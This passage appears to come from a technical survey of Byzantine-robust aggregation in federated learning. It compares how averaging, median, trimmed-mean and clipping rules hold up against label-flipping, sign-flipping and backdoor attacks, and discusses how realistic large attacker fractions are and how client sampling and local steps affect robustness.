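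Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten clients, one of which changed every label $b$ to $9-b$. The table gives accuracy in per cent. FABA repeatedly discards the vector furthest from the average. LFighter groups the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser ones, assuming they come from clients with flipped labels.

| Data | Mean | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
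|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 94.2 | 94.0 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| $\alpha = 0.03$ | 83.1 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 85.1 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$, no false labels | 94.6 | 91.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

The mean was the most accurate only at $\alpha = 0.01$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, which many papers call extreme, FABA and LFighter were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the mean. When the poisoned client changed fewer of its labels, the mean was also the most accurate at $\alpha = 0.03$.

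The last two rows also show that at $\alpha = 0.01$, the mean lost 9.5 points to false labels, at least as much as any other rule in the table. It still finished ahead because the robust rules had already lost more by discounting honest clients with unusual data. This is a good reason to use the mean on such data, but only if it is certain that attackers can do no more than change labels.

The result does not cover sign-flipping or inner-product manipulation. In those attacks, clients do not follow the training procedure, and a client that can send any vector can exceed any fixed limit $A$.

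In a separate test, Peng and colleagues gave each of the ten clients images of a different digit. The mean was again the most accurate rule, but no rule matched the accuracy of training without false labels. Part of this loss came from missing data. Only the poisoned client had images of its digit, so even a server that excluded that client would have had no correctly labelled examples of that digit, which made up a tenth of the images.

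### When a hospital is the attacker

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured these two losses separately in networks of medical institutions, using data on heart disease from four hospitals, breast cancer survival from six regions and skin lesions from six centres. The data differ naturally between institutions, and the amounts vary greatly. The largest skin centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest 1.9%. Malkani made each institution the attacker in turn. A hospital could also send false updates without malice, because of a badly calibrated scanner or a mistake in converting labels.

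Some rules cannot be used in such small groups. Four hospitals with one attacker are too few for Krum and for Bulyan, which needs seven clients to tolerate one attacker. The trimmed mean keeps only the middle two values, which makes it the median. ALIE's usual formula also fails, because it gives $z = 0$ and the attacker sends the mean.

For each attack, Malkani ran a control in which the attacking hospital was absent and the others trained on exactly the same minibatches as before. If $M$ is the model's score, the change caused by the attack is

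$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{honest}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{absent}} - M_{\text{honest}})}_{\text{data loss}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{absent}})}_{\text{attack damage}} .$$

The table gives both parts, in percentage points of accuracy, for the case where the largest institution attacks. Attack damage is an average over sign-flipping, label flipping, random noise and inner-product manipulation. The weighted versions weight each institution by how much data it has. A positive number means the model did better with the attacker than without it.

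| Rule | Skin: data loss | Skin: attack damage | Heart: data loss | Heart: attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −10.6 | −8.5 | −8.2 | −7.2 |
| Mean, weighted | −15.9 | −17.6 | −1.9 | −15.7 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 | −19.1 | +0.3 |
| Median, weighted | −11.4 | −25.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Centred clipping | −10.4 | −2.9 | −19.0 | −1.2 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | −15.6 | −16.1 | −3.1 | −11.1 |
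| Trimmed mean, weighted | −12.1 | −3.0 | −20.6 | +6.0 |

On the heart data, the unweighted median lost almost 19 points in total, but nearly all of this loss also occurred in the control, where the largest hospital was merely absent, so the attack itself explains little of it. Malkani attributes the loss to missing honest data, but that can explain only part of it, because the plain mean lost just 8.2 points from the same absence. The rest probably comes from applying the median to three very different hospitals.

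When all centres were honest, weighting updates by data share raised the plain mean's accuracy from 49.6% to 54.8% on the skin data and from 70.9% to 74.3% on the heart data. But weighting also gives an attacker with a large share of the data more influence. If a centre with 53.4% of the weight and typical data flips the sign of its update without enlarging it, the weighted mean becomes $1 - 2 \times 0.534 = -0.07$ times the honest update, so the step reverses.

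The weighted median fails more completely. It is the value at which the running total of the weights reaches one half, so a centre with more than half the weight determines the result in every coordinate. The largest skin centre had this control even when honest, and the other five gained almost nothing from taking part. When the largest centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. The weighted trimmed mean avoids this problem because it discards the extreme values without regard to weight and uses the weights only to average the rest. An attacker could still gain influence by overstating how much data it holds, but Malkani assumed that all institutions report their dataset sizes truthfully.

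The unweighted median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all gave the least influence to institutions whose updates were far from the rest, which were not always the smallest. On the heart data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, had the least influence, at 49% to 66% of what it would have had under equal averaging. On the skin data, the largest centre had the least, and its influence fell to 48% with the median. The smallest skin centre gained influence, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% with the mean to 91.3% with the geometric median.

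Average accuracy can also hide harm to a single hospital. On the heart data, ALIE with $z = 1$ was the mildest attack on average, but under the median it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points. Under the plain mean, that hospital's accuracy hardly changed.

These results come from simple models, and the regional results for breast cancer are unreliable because the test data include only 32 deaths. With one attacker, robust rules did much better than the mean on the skin and breast cancer data when Malkani averaged over all attackers. On the heart data, their accuracy was 64% to 65%, no better than the mean's 64.3%.

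### How many clients could an attacker control?

An attacker who controls one hospital in a group of four controls 25% of the clients, but controlling the same share of a phone network is much harder. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that controlling 25% of the roughly one billion installations of Google's Gboard keyboard would take 250 million phones. They argued that attackers could realistically reach at most 0.1% of clients if they only corrupted data, and at most 0.01% if they sent false updates, which requires breaking into the devices.

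Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker would have to either buy phones at about $25 each or rent or build a large network of hacked devices, and then keep its code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of clients, but would probably also control the server, which is trusted in the usual threat model. Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered false updates from banks and hospitals unlikely, because contracts bind these institutions and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards make deliberate attacks less likely but do not rule out the faults Malkani describes.

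In their experiments with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, attacks within these limits lowered the accuracy of robust rules by less than one percentage point. Shortening long updates worked as well as more complicated rules. They concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. On CIFAR-10, corrupted data at 0.1% of clients lowered the accuracy of averaging from 86.6% to 85.1%, and false updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction gives losses of 2 points for corrupted data and 10 for false updates, but its results section gives about 5 and 2.

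The conclusion about plain averaging is too strong for false updates. The attackers enlarged their updates by a factor such as $10^{20}$, so the first attacker drawn ruined the model. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01% are Byzantine, it first draws an attacker after about 200 rounds on average, and almost certainly within 1,000. But the researchers scored each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model ruined in round 200 was still scored by its best accuracy before then. A real server would get that accuracy only if it noticed the failure and restored an earlier copy of the model.

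Later researchers disagree about the limits. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts them when testing a new attack. Peng and colleagues consider them too restrictive, and give false labels to 10% to 30% of clients in their experiments.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) questioned the cost argument by pricing hacked devices at $100 each and fake accounts at $1. Their test used about 3,400 genuine clients and a server that shortened long updates. Hacking 170 clients (5% of the total) cost $17,000 and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. When fake clients made up 10% of the total, they cost $378 and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. At 30%, they cost $1,458 and lowered it by 17 points.

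The earlier paper assumed that providers already block fake accounts, and argued that a provider facing millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. The realistic fraction of malicious clients therefore depends heavily on how well a service checks that each client is a genuine device.

### Testing attacks under practical conditions

Chen and colleagues call a Byzantine share of 1% to 10% practical, at least a hundred times the earlier limit for false updates. They changed several other conditions that are common in laboratory tests:

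- Attackers cannot see honest clients' updates, only those of other attackers.
- The server draws ten of 100 clients at random each round, so attackers cannot count on taking part.
- Clients have different data, computing power and connections, and some drop out before sending an update.
- The server uses FedAvg without a robust rule, as most platforms do.
- The tests include text and tables as well as images.

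Their software includes two versions of the simplest attack. SignFlip reverses the signs of a client's local gradient updates, and UpdateFlip reverses the direction of the whole model update before the client sends it. For a client that takes one gradient step, these are the same, because changing every sign in a vector reverses its direction. They can differ over several local steps if SignFlip reverses each step, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. It is unclear from the paper's description of the software whether SignFlip does this.

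Chen and colleagues give no damage figures for either version. They left out their results for attacks on overall accuracy because those results were incomplete. Their conclusion that laboratory tests overstate the danger is therefore based on backdoor attacks. Several of these succeeded almost every time under ideal conditions but became unreliable under practical ones. On a dataset of Texas hospital records, one of four attacks remained effective and the other three were much weaker. It is unknown whether sign-flipping weakens in the same way.

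They also underestimate how often attackers can take part. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at only $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, when the server draws a tenth of the clients each round, but this is the chance that one particular client is drawn all five times. If ten of the 100 clients are Byzantine, the server draws at least one of them in 67% of rounds and has about a 13% chance of doing so five rounds in a row.

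### Rounds with too many attackers

Drawing clients at random protects a server when attackers are very rare, but can expose it otherwise. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server must draw to keep an honest majority. In one of their experiments, 30 of 150 clients were Byzantine and training lasted 500 rounds. The table shows how often at least half of the clients drawn would be Byzantine.

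| Clients drawn per round | Chance in one round | Expected number in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 14 |
| 20 | 0.11% | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.003% | 0.01 |

In the experiment, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. The test was severe because the Byzantine clients could set every model parameter to zero whenever there were more of them than the server had prepared for. A few bad rounds might do little lasting harm under milder attacks.

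For $T$ rounds, the paper proves that an honest majority in every round has probability at least $p$ if the server draws at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-p)\bigr)}{\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\delta(1-\delta)}} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients. For 500 rounds and $p = 0.99$, this is 26 clients when 10% are Byzantine and 57 when 20% are, so the formula is cautious compared with the experiment. It does not depend on the total number of clients, so 26 is also enough for a network of a million phones. At the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, it gives only six.

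Sampling clients makes robust aggregation harder even when most of those sampled are honest. If 15 of 150 clients are Byzantine and the server samples 26 per round, it must allow for up to 11 attackers among the 26 to be safe. The lowest possible robustness coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, is then 2.75, compared with 0.125 if all 150 clients took part. Sampling more clients helps, but Allouah and colleagues proved that the benefit levels off. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, sampling about a fifth is enough for the error to reach the best possible order.

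Momentum is also less useful when the server selects few clients in each round. In a large network, the server may select a given phone only a few times during training, so the phone has too few recent gradients to average.

### Several local steps

Like momentum, local steps can reduce the noise in client updates. A client that takes $K$ small steps sends roughly the average of $K$ minibatch gradients, so the noise part of $V$ falls to about $1/K$ of its original size. In the earlier example, where noise and client differences each contributed 4 to $V$, ten local steps would reduce $V$ from 8 to about 4.4, because the part caused by different data remains. In tests on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues found that increasing $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

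This seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, in which sign-flipping destroyed FedAvg with 50 local steps. But their server used plain averaging, and their attackers could lengthen their updates by moving up the loss gradient at every step. Allouah and colleagues used robust aggregation rules and reduced the clients' learning rate in proportion to $1/K$. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with 50 local steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker moved more than 100 times as far as the honest client. With a learning rate of 0.002, the attacker moves 0.105 away from the minimum and the honest client moves 0.095 towards it. The smaller learning rate removes almost all of the attacker's advantage, but the honest client also makes only about a tenth as much progress per round.
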